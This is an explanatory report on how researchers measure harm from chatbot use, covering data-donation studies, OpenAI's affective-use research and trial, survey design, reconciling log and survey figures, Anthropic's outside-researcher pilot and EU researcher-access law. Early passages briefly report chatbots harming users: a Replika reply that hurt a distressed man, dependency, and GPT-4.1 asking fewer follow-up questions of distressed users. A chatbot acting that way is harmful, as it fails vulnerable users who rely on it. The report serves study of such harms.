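The researchers found signs of harm in 12 transcripts (10.5%), each from a different person. The most common were negative emotions, some of them brief, but dependency also appeared. When one man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, it asked for his name, which left him angry and heartbroken. The coders excluded distress that had begun elsewhere and that users only described to the AI, which reduces the risk of attributing harm to the chatbot that it did not cause.

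Nguyen and colleagues judged harm from the transcripts alone, although participants had also answered a survey. They therefore could not identify people who were harmed after a conversation or who disagreed that they had been harmed. One participant told the chatbot that it would be to blame if a relationship ended badly. A later survey could have asked whether the relationship ended and whether the participant still blamed the chatbot.

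Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, linked chats from the same collection to the donors' survey scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness. They also studied 110 people who talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. Over that time, the model's replies contained fewer follow-up questions when users were distressed. Replies to people with high psychological risk scores also seemed to contain fewer questions, although Chu and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory. They needed the scores to look for such a difference among people whose messages showed similar distress.

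### What is lost at each stage

By the last stage of the overreliance study, 193 of the 303 people surveyed were missing. The 12 people with signs of harm make up 10.9% of the remaining 110, and chance alone gives a range of about 6% to 18%. The missing people widen the range much further:

| Assumption about the 193 missing people | Signs of harm among all 303 |
|---|---|
| None had such chats | 4% |
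| Half as common as among the 110 | 7% |
| As common as among the 110 | 11% |
| Twice as common as among the 110 | 18% |
| All had such chats | 68% |

Each stage loses different people. Those who refused to share may have had the most painful chats, while those who sent screenshots may have struggled with the export. Removing pure role-play is sensible because a character's despair is not the user's, but it could exclude the beginning of a serious case. One participant in the delusions study started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

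When some survey respondents don't donate their chats, the linked data can also show a relationship that doesn't exist among all respondents. Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey, half of them are attached to their AI companion, and 10% of each half have been harmed. Harmed users who feel no attachment have already deleted the app, and only 20% of them donate their chats, compared with 60% of everyone else. The donors include 30 harmed people among 300 attached users (10%) and 10 among 280 others (3.6%). Attachment appears to almost triple the risk, although it makes no difference among the full 1,000.

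*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) tried to correct for such losses. It paid 1,131 Character.AI users $4 each to take a survey and offered them another $20 for their chats, which 237 (21%) provided. It then used Heckman selection models, which estimate how likely each person was to donate and adjust the results for unmeasured traits that affect both donation and well-being. The adjustment is most trustworthy when researchers know of something that affects whether people donate but is otherwise unrelated to their well-being. A randomly varied payment would be ideal, but a flat $20 bonus can't serve this purpose because everyone is offered the same amount.

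The small number of remaining cases also limits the conclusions. There are 490 possible pairs of the 14 behaviours and 35 harms, but only 12 people in whom to observe them. The overreliance study can show that dependency and deference to the AI sometimes occur together, but not which behaviours predict harm.

### OpenAI's survey joined to ChatGPT use

A company can link surveys to its logs without asking users to export their data. Phang, Lampe and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), and ran a separate trial with the MIT Media Lab. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak to ChatGPT, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use.

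The researchers ran 25 automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, affection or pet names. Nobody read the conversations, and the system stored only the labels, tied to an internal user number. The researchers compared a random group of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day.

Most power users rarely or never triggered most classifiers, but for a small number, some classifiers detected emotional signs in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would almost completely hide this group.

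In November 2024, Phang and colleagues used a pop-up on the ChatGPT website to invite both groups to answer 11 questions, and 4,076 people did. The answers carried the same user numbers as the labels, so the researchers could compare the two. People who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with signs of affection or seeking support. This is modest evidence that the classifiers and the answers both reflect something real.

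The comparison covered only about 400 people, roughly a tenth of those who answered, because it required at least 80% of a user's conversations to be in English. The pop-up appeared only on the website, so people who used ChatGPT only on a phone could not take part, even though voice mode had started on phones. The survey also measured feelings about ChatGPT rather than harm, and a person who considers it a friend may be better off.

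### The 28-day trial

For the trial, the researchers recruited 2,539 people, gave them special ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use these for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a voice with a neutral manner or a voice with a more engaging one, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or topics of their choice, which made nine combinations. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. The 981 people who completed the study received $100 each.

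In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) detected no significant effect of mode or topic on the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whatever their assigned condition.

The trial and the platform data agreed about heavy use but not about voice:

| Question | Platform data | Trial |
|---|---|---|
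| Do heavier users show more emotional signs? | Yes | Yes |
| Does a small group account for much of the heavy or emotional use? | Yes | Yes |
| Do voice conversations contain more emotional signs than text? | Yes, 3 to 10 times as often on most classifiers | No clear evidence |

Phang and colleagues suggest that, outside the trial, people who want emotional contact choose voice. Someone with only the platform data could easily have concluded that voice makes people attached to ChatGPT. In the trial, the researchers assigned each participant's mode, so users' preferences could not have produced the difference between modes.

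The researchers randomly assigned the mode and the topic, so the assignment supports causal claims only about those. Participants chose how long to use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum, so heavy use could be a cause or an effect of the worse outcomes linked to it. Participants who had less contact with others at the start did tend to use ChatGPT slightly more. Another possibility is that a divorce or illness during the month led to both more chatting and more loneliness. The link is also weak. The correlation between time spent and change in social contact was −0.217, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

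Phang and colleagues reported an earlier and more favourable result for voice. After adjusting for how long people used ChatGPT, they found voice users less lonely and less dependent than text users. The unadjusted comparison is safer, because the assigned mode may affect how long people use ChatGPT, and adjusting for that time can undo the benefit of random assignment. Suppose an engaging voice draws mildly lonely people into talking for an hour a day, while only very lonely people type for that long. Among people who spent an hour a day, voice users would then be less lonely than text users even if voice had no effect on loneliness.

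Several features of the trial limit what its null result means:

- There was no group without a chatbot. On average, participants ended the month less lonely but with less social contact, and nobody can tell whether ChatGPT contributed to either change.
- Only 39% of those recruited finished. If one of the voices upset people so much that they quit, its remaining users would look healthier than they should.
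- With about 330 people in each mode, the trial could reliably detect differences of about a fifth of a standard deviation or more. A severe harm to one person in 100 would have affected about three people in each mode.

Smaller trials have even less chance of detecting rare harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had 183 participants. A trial of that size, split into two equal groups, can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

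Researchers could test whether heavy use itself causes harm by randomly encouraging some people to change how much they use a chatbot. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* included a version of this comparison, between 60 people who carried on as usual and 89 whom the researchers encouraged to use AI for social and emotional conversations over five weeks.

If the researchers suspect harm, it is more ethical to encourage people to cut down. Suppose a reminder sent to a random half of a study's participants reduces the share of heavy users from 30% to 20% and the share who are very lonely from 22% to 21%. For every 100 people sent the reminder, 10 fewer are heavy users and one fewer is very lonely. If the reminder affects loneliness only by reducing use, then cutting down lowers the risk of being very lonely by about 10 percentage points among those who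 respond to the reminder.

### A practical design

A study of harm from messages like Dana's could combine the strengths of these projects. The numbers below are invented.

The researchers randomly invite 30,000 adults from a national address list, and 6,000 answer a short survey. In the past six months, 1,200 of these respondents have sent someone a personal message that a chatbot wrote, and 60 of the 1,200 report that it damaged a relationship. If the researchers asked all 1,200 for their logs and a quarter agreed, they would get only about 15 logs from people who reported harm.

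It is better to put more effort and money into persuading all 60 people who reported harm to share their logs, and to ask a random 300 of the other 1,140. If half of each group agrees, the study has 30 logs from people who reported harm and 150 for comparison. Each of the 30 stands for two people, and each of the 150 for 7.6. If six of the comparison logs contain confirmed signs of harm, the survey missed harm to an estimated 46 people, with a range from under 20 to almost 100. These weights assume that people who agreed resemble those in the same group who refused.

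**Removal of names on the user's device.** Donors in the four-country study ran a script that removed names before uploading anything. For a study of relationships, the software should replace each name with a consistent label, such as "Person 1", so that a reader can follow what happens between Dana and her brother. Donors should be able to review the result and delete parts of it, and the software should record only how much they deleted. The researchers can then run their models on their own computers, as Nguyen and colleagues did, so that no outside company receives the chats. Dana's brother still hasn't consented, which is a reason to keep only the passages the study needs.

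Researchers can give participants a short survey every two weeks for three months, asking about messages they have sent, whether they would send them again, and how often they speak to their family. Comparing each person's weeks of heavy and light use removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as a difficult childhood. This comparison doesn't remove the effect of events like a bereavement, so the survey should ask about those too. Collecting the logs once, at the end, is less intrusive than continuous monitoring. The logs should include the months before the invitation, when participants didn't know that anyone would read them.

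For comparison, all participants answer the same questions about difficult messages they wrote themselves. To test causation, the researchers could ask a random half to wait until the next day before sending anything a chatbot has drafted for them. The experiment is low-risk, and participants can understand it and agree to it in advance. But like the earlier A/B test for regret, it could need about 1,500 answers in each half, which would take several rounds of recruitment or a company's help.

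The researchers contact all participants again after six and twelve months, including those who have stopped using chatbots. They store contact details separately from the logs and, after the last survey, destroy the key that links the two. They also need to decide at the start who will respond if a log or an answer suggests that someone is in danger, and explain this arrangement to participants before they consent.

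At the last follow-up, participants could pass a short questionnaire to the person who received their message. Dana's brother could then describe the quarrel himself, if she were willing to send it and he were willing to answer. The researchers should report how many questionnaires never came back, since the recipients who were hurt most may be the least likely to answer.

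## Combining the sources and opening them to outside checks

Few organisations will link survey answers to logs so thoroughly. Most will have separate figures from logs, surveys and complaints, and will need to check whether these describe the same amount of harm.

### Three figures for one service

In an invented example, a chatbot has the same 1 million users all year, and they have 10 million conversations with it a week. The company wants to know how often the chatbot damages its users' relationships. After correction for a classifier's errors, an estimated 0.05% of conversations show signs of such damage. In a survey of a random sample of users, 2% say the chatbot damaged one of their relationships in the past year. Over the same year, the company receives 60 complaints about damaged relationships.

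Journalists could report this as one conversation in 2,000, one user in 50 or one user in about 17,000. The figures differ because they use different units and periods.

The classifier's rate amounts to 5,000 conversations a week. These could come from 1,000 people (0.1% of users) if each affected user has five of them, or from 5,000 people (0.5%) if each has one. The number of people affected over a year also depends on whether the harm affects the same people every week.

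| Affected conversations per person per week | Users affected in a week | In a year, if always the same people | In a year, if different people each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| One | 0.5% | 0.5% | 26% |

The survey's 2% is possible in both rows. It represents 20,000 people, and the logs contain about 260,000 affected conversations a year, so each person would have an average of 13. Someone might have about that many by returning to a quarrel five times a week for two or three weeks, or once a week for three months.

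The survey also misses users who don't connect their quarrel with the chatbot. If only half of those affected make the connection, the true number is 40,000, with an average of 6.5 conversations each. Some harm leaves no sign in a log, so the survey and the logs can give similar totals while counting partly different people.

The 60 complaints would come from 0.3% of the 20,000 people. In the typical drug study, doctors report about 6% of side effects, but a much lower rate is plausible here because few people would fill in a form about a quarrel. The complaints are consistent with the survey but give it little support, since 60 complaints could also come from 1,000 harmed users or 60,000.

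### Disagreements that point to a faulty measure

A yearly count of people affected by a harm can't be lower than a weekly count for the same population. If the survey had found 500 people affected in a year (0.05%), while the logs suggested at least 1,000 in a single week, either most affected users did not recognise the harm or one of the measures was wrong.

To rule out the problem of recognition, the company could count only users who blame the chatbot in their own words. If 10,000 accounts contained such a statement over the year, a survey result of 0.05% would miss at least 95% of the people who had already written about the harm. Either the survey failed or the classifier mislabelled the conversations. Reading 100 of those conversations, with permission, would probably show which.

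Staff can also use complaints to test the classifier. Suppose they find the conversations behind 50 of the 60 complaints and confirm signs of harm in 40. If the classifier had flagged only eight of those 40, its sensitivity on them would be 20%, with a range of roughly 10% to 35% to allow for chance. If the company had assumed a sensitivity of 80% when correcting its estimate, the true rate could be about 0.2% of conversations instead of 0.05%. People tend to complain about serious cases, which should be easier to detect, so the classifier might miss an even larger share of ordinary ones.

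### Giving the result as a range

The survey is the best starting point here because it counts people over a year. Suppose 2% of respondents report harm, a decoy question shows that up to 1% of respondents tick yes carelessly, and follow-up interviews suggest that up to half of the affected users don't recognise or admit the harm. If each error is as large as it could be, correcting only for careless answers gives a true rate of about 1%, correcting only for unreported harm gives 4%, and correcting for both gives 2% because the errors cancel out.

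The company could then report that the chatbot damaged a relationship for 1% to 4% of current users in the past year, or 10,000 to 40,000 people. This assumes that users who answered the survey resemble those who didn't, and that people who blame the chatbot are right about the cause. The estimate leaves out the other people in those relationships. The logs are compatible with the range, because they imply 6.5 to 26 affected conversations per affected user, and an average user has about 520 conversations a year.

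This check would be much stronger if it also included the number of different accounts that had an affected conversation during the year. Only the company could count these accounts, and it could do so without anyone reading a chat.

### Why a company's own figures are hard to trust

When a company chooses the question, holds the data and decides what to publish, it can mislead people without publishing anything false. The invented company could announce that 99.95% of conversations show no damage to relationships without mentioning the survey.

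Selective publication can also create a false trend. Suppose a company tracks 20 harms, none of which is becoming more or less common. Because of random variation, about ten will appear to fall from one year to the next. If the company publishes only those ten, its product will seem to have become safer. Outsiders could detect this only if they knew about the other ten, so a company that wants people to believe its figures should announce what it will measure before it looks at the results.

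Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that analyses by AI companies "often answer the lab's questions" rather than those of outside researchers. Readers also can't tell what a company found but didn't publish, even though companies sometimes publish unflattering results, as Anthropic did with its study of disempowerment.

### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude conversations and analyse the data with Anthropic Insights. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

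Each study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Before sharing the results, Anthropic's staff read every cluster description and changed or removed some.

| Group | Source of conversations | Clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

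The Oxford row leaves out the only set of results that Anthropic dropped in full, which it did because a prompt was badly worded. Anthropic says it otherwise withheld only descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, told the researchers why, and shared most other evidence of misuse.

These shares are small, but they could matter for rare harms. In a study of 250,000 conversations, 4.28% is about 10,700 conversations, while a harm with a rate of 0.05% would appear in only 125. Fraud or harassment could be concentrated in clusters about evading safeguards, though damage to relationships is unlikely to be. An outside auditor could read the withheld clusters to check for such concentration and to confirm that the clusters fit the stated reason for withholding them.

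The agreements limited Anthropic's review to user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. The groups could publish findings inconvenient for the company. Review for accuracy is broad enough that it could be misused, but Anthropic reports using it only to request corrections to how drafts described its tool.

The groups were less independent in other respects. Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted, paid for the analysis and made the final decision on which results to share. It also left out business customers. METR's sample included only people who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data, so it may not represent other users of Claude Code.

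The outside researchers also had fewer chances than Anthropic's staff to correct a bad question. Staff revise their questions over several weeks, but the researchers would have needed a new privacy review each time they saw results. They tested their questions on WildChat instead. WildChat contains more casual and creative writing than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic responded with its written guidance on interpreting clusters.

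Anthropic has published the results that each group received, so anyone can reanalyse them. But nobody outside the company can check whether the model labelled the conversations correctly, and the audit at Imperial College tested only privacy.

In August 2026, Oxford and METR had only early results. The Oxford group found that users tended to push back in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed, but this does not show how users felt afterwards. METR's results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. These results rely on Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI, although the estimates correlated with known times from an earlier study.

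### What the Stanford group found

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. They had a model rate the stakes of each task by whether the user could undo the result, who would see it and how much damage an error could do. A personal note would rank low, and a contract or a regulatory filing would rank high.

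Of the conversations with a task to rate, 44% were "consequential" and 12% "high-stakes", for a total of 56%. But 34% of all conversations had no task to rate, so the two categories make up only about 37% of the whole sample. Anthropic summarises the finding as "over half of Claude conversations", which is far too high. Readers can easily spot the error because the Stanford group published its denominator.

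Their other main findings were:

- In 72% of conversations, the user led and Claude assisted.
- Conversations averaged 12.4 turns for high-stakes tasks and 6.5 for the least important ones.
- Something slowed the user's progress in 49.7% of conversations, and in 78.7% of these the user actively tried to fix the problem.

None of these is a measure of harm. A high-stakes conversation shows potential harm at most. Shao and colleagues found that problems along the way often helped users clarify what they wanted. The most serious errors, such as a faulty contract clause that a user accepts without question, may cause no delay.

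Some results also have more than one plausible interpretation. Users substantially reworked Claude's output in 60% of consequential conversations but only 52% of high-stakes ones, where they more often asked for explanations. Shao and colleagues first suggest that people scrutinise the output most closely when the stakes are highest, but later suggest that human oversight may weaken in those cases. Someone would have to read the conversations to decide between these interpretations.

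The evidence that the labels are accurate is weak. For each question, the researchers labelled ten WildChat conversations and compared their labels with a model's. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, so the researchers rewrote the prompts until agreement on those ten reached 100%. That score came from the same conversations they had used to improve the prompts, and even a perfect score on ten new ones would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

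They then ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the labels were spread, using *normalised entropy*, which is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common. The question about stakes scored 0.75, so the model used several categories. But a model that chose labels at random would score close to 1, so the score doesn't measure accuracy.

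Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the labels on Claude data, and that results from one company's chatbot may not apply to others or to AI agents. They also write that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for not complying with its usage policies. Anthropic makes a narrower claim, that it shared most evidence of misuse. Anyone studying misuse with these data would need to know which description is right.

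### Other routes to the data

In 2024, Nicholas compared data donation, company transparency reports and direct access to logs. At the time, no major AI company publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers. The table adds Anthropic's approach, in which a company runs the analysis for outsiders.

| Route | Who chooses the question | What outsiders receive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data donation | Researchers | Full conversations from volunteers | Volunteers may differ from other users |
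| Transparency report | The company | Totals | Outsiders can't check the method |
| Analysis run by the company | Researchers, after company review | Totals and descriptions | Outsiders can't check the labels |
| Legal right of access | Researchers, with a regulator's approval | Whatever the regulator specifies | Slow, and may not cover all chats |

Users can donate their data to researchers without approval from the company or a regulator, but the company still influences what they can donate. If it builds a direct connection for researchers, it could let users share their own messages but not the chatbot's replies. Users in the EU and California have a more reliable option because they have a legal right to download their personal data. Researchers can also offer a browser extension that copies what users see, but extensions stop working when a company redesigns its site, are hard to use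 with mobile apps, and may expose researchers to lawsuits.

Donated conversations let researchers test a classifier against human judgement, while company totals cover far more users. The AI Observatory, which pools existing collections of conversations, can help outsiders check a company's findings, but it can't supply a missing total such as the number of affected accounts in a year.

### Whether EU platform law reaches chatbots

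The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, gives approved researchers a right to request internal data from the largest services. This right covers services that the European Commission has designated as reaching at least 45 million people a month in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply.

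It is unsettled whether the designation covers ordinary chats. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) argues that it covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information and not "the part that talks". *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that a wider reading is possible, because OpenAI must assess risks from its search engine and any "related systems", which could include the chat function. *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (Mast, 2026) considers the designation defensible but expects its effects to depend on how the Commission applies it.

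Research on harm depends heavily on the answer. Dana's request for a message to her brother needed no web search, so on the narrow reading researchers could study how ChatGPT selects news sources but not conversations like hers. The wider reading fits the law's purpose better, because companies must assess risks including harm to minors and to mental well-being, and much of that harm would not show up in searches.

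Researchers need approval from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, to request data about ChatGPT. The regulator's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* requires them to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and show that they need it to study risks to society in the EU. They must also publish their results free of charge.

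The regulator has 80 working days to decide on a request, and can take longer if it explains why. If it approves the request, the company has 15 days to ask for changes. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, which reproduces the law, lists only two grounds for doing so: the company doesn't have the data, or access would create serious security weaknesses or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. The company must also propose another way to provide access.

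The regulator can have researchers work in a secure computing environment, where they analyse the data without taking copies. If the data included conversations, outsiders could finally check a company's labels against the text. They would also have to comply with data protection law, which could be difficult for chats about health or other people. A request for the number of affected accounts would be much simpler, because no conversation would leave the company.

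The process has been slow for the services it already covers. *If at first you don’t succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application site opened, and was refused on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven criteria. Two of the team's members had taken part in a pilot to discuss how the process should work, so inexperience does not fully explain the refusal.

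*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May, and that no researcher had obtained access. In an earlier survey by the Irish regulator, 103 researchers expected to submit 602 applications in the first year, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what’s next*. After nearly seven months, all researchers combined had submitted about a twelfth of that number.

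In September, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results, take readers away from news sites. This is a useful precedent for AI products, but it concerns search. If a researcher applied for ChatGPT data in early January 2027, the regulator could take until about the end of April to decide.

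### Companies' reasons for limiting access

Privacy is the strongest reason to withhold data from outside researchers. Nicholas notes that people may avoid useful applications if they fear that strangers will see what they write. Researchers who receive raw logs could also end up holding illegal images. These are good reasons not to share transcripts freely, but much weaker reasons to withhold a classifier's error rates or the number of people affected, which reveal almost nothing about any individual.

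Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Nicholas gives the example of researchers at Berkeley who trained an open model on 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations for about $300. They estimated, using GPT-4 as the judge, that it reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality. A competitor with millions of logs could do more. But nobody can train a chatbot on a table of totals, and a secure environment can prevent copying. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) similarly states that commercial concerns may justify changing how researchers get access, but not automatically refusing it.

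Outside research can also damage a company's reputation by showing that its product harms people or works worse than advertised. This gives the company a reason to resist access, but the public needs outside checks precisely because they can reveal such problems. Anthropic accepts this principle in its privacy rules for the pilot, which treat unflattering findings as research results, not privacy harms.

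The work involved is a more serious objection. Anthropic found the pilot slow and labour-intensive, even with three partners it knew well, and has not decided how far to expand it. Companies could reduce this work by testing a shared set of questions thoroughly once, then running it every few months and publishing the results. This would lose some of the variety that makes outside research valuable, so companies would still need to accept some new questions.

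More access will not necessarily reduce harm. Nicholas describes a common criticism among scholars that transparency achieves little when nobody has the power to act on what it reveals. The DSA has an advantage here because the Commission can require a company to share data and can also investigate it.

### What a published harm figure should state

The checklist below uses the invented service as an example and adds further invented details. If a headline has room for only a few items, it should prioritise population, period and unit, because leaving them out can make a harm look many times larger or smaller than it is.

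| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Whom the figure describes | The service's 1 million current users |
| Exclusions | Who is missing, and how this could change the result | Former users, and the other people in damaged relationships; the total number harmed is probably higher |
| Period | When the harm occurred | The 12 months before the survey |
| Unit | What the percentage counts, and out of how many | 1% to 4% of users; separately, 0.05% of conversations in a week |
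| Consent | What people agreed to, and how many refused | Survey: signed consent, 60% declined. Logs: notice with a right to object, 3% objected |
| Classifier error | Sensitivity and precision, and which conversations the test used | 80% sensitivity, 40% precision, based on 2,000 of the service's own conversations |
| Funding and control | Who paid, who chose the question and who could block publication | The company paid; a university chose the question and could publish without approval |
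| Outside checks | Who could examine the data, and what they could see | A second university read a random sample of labelled conversations, with users' permission |
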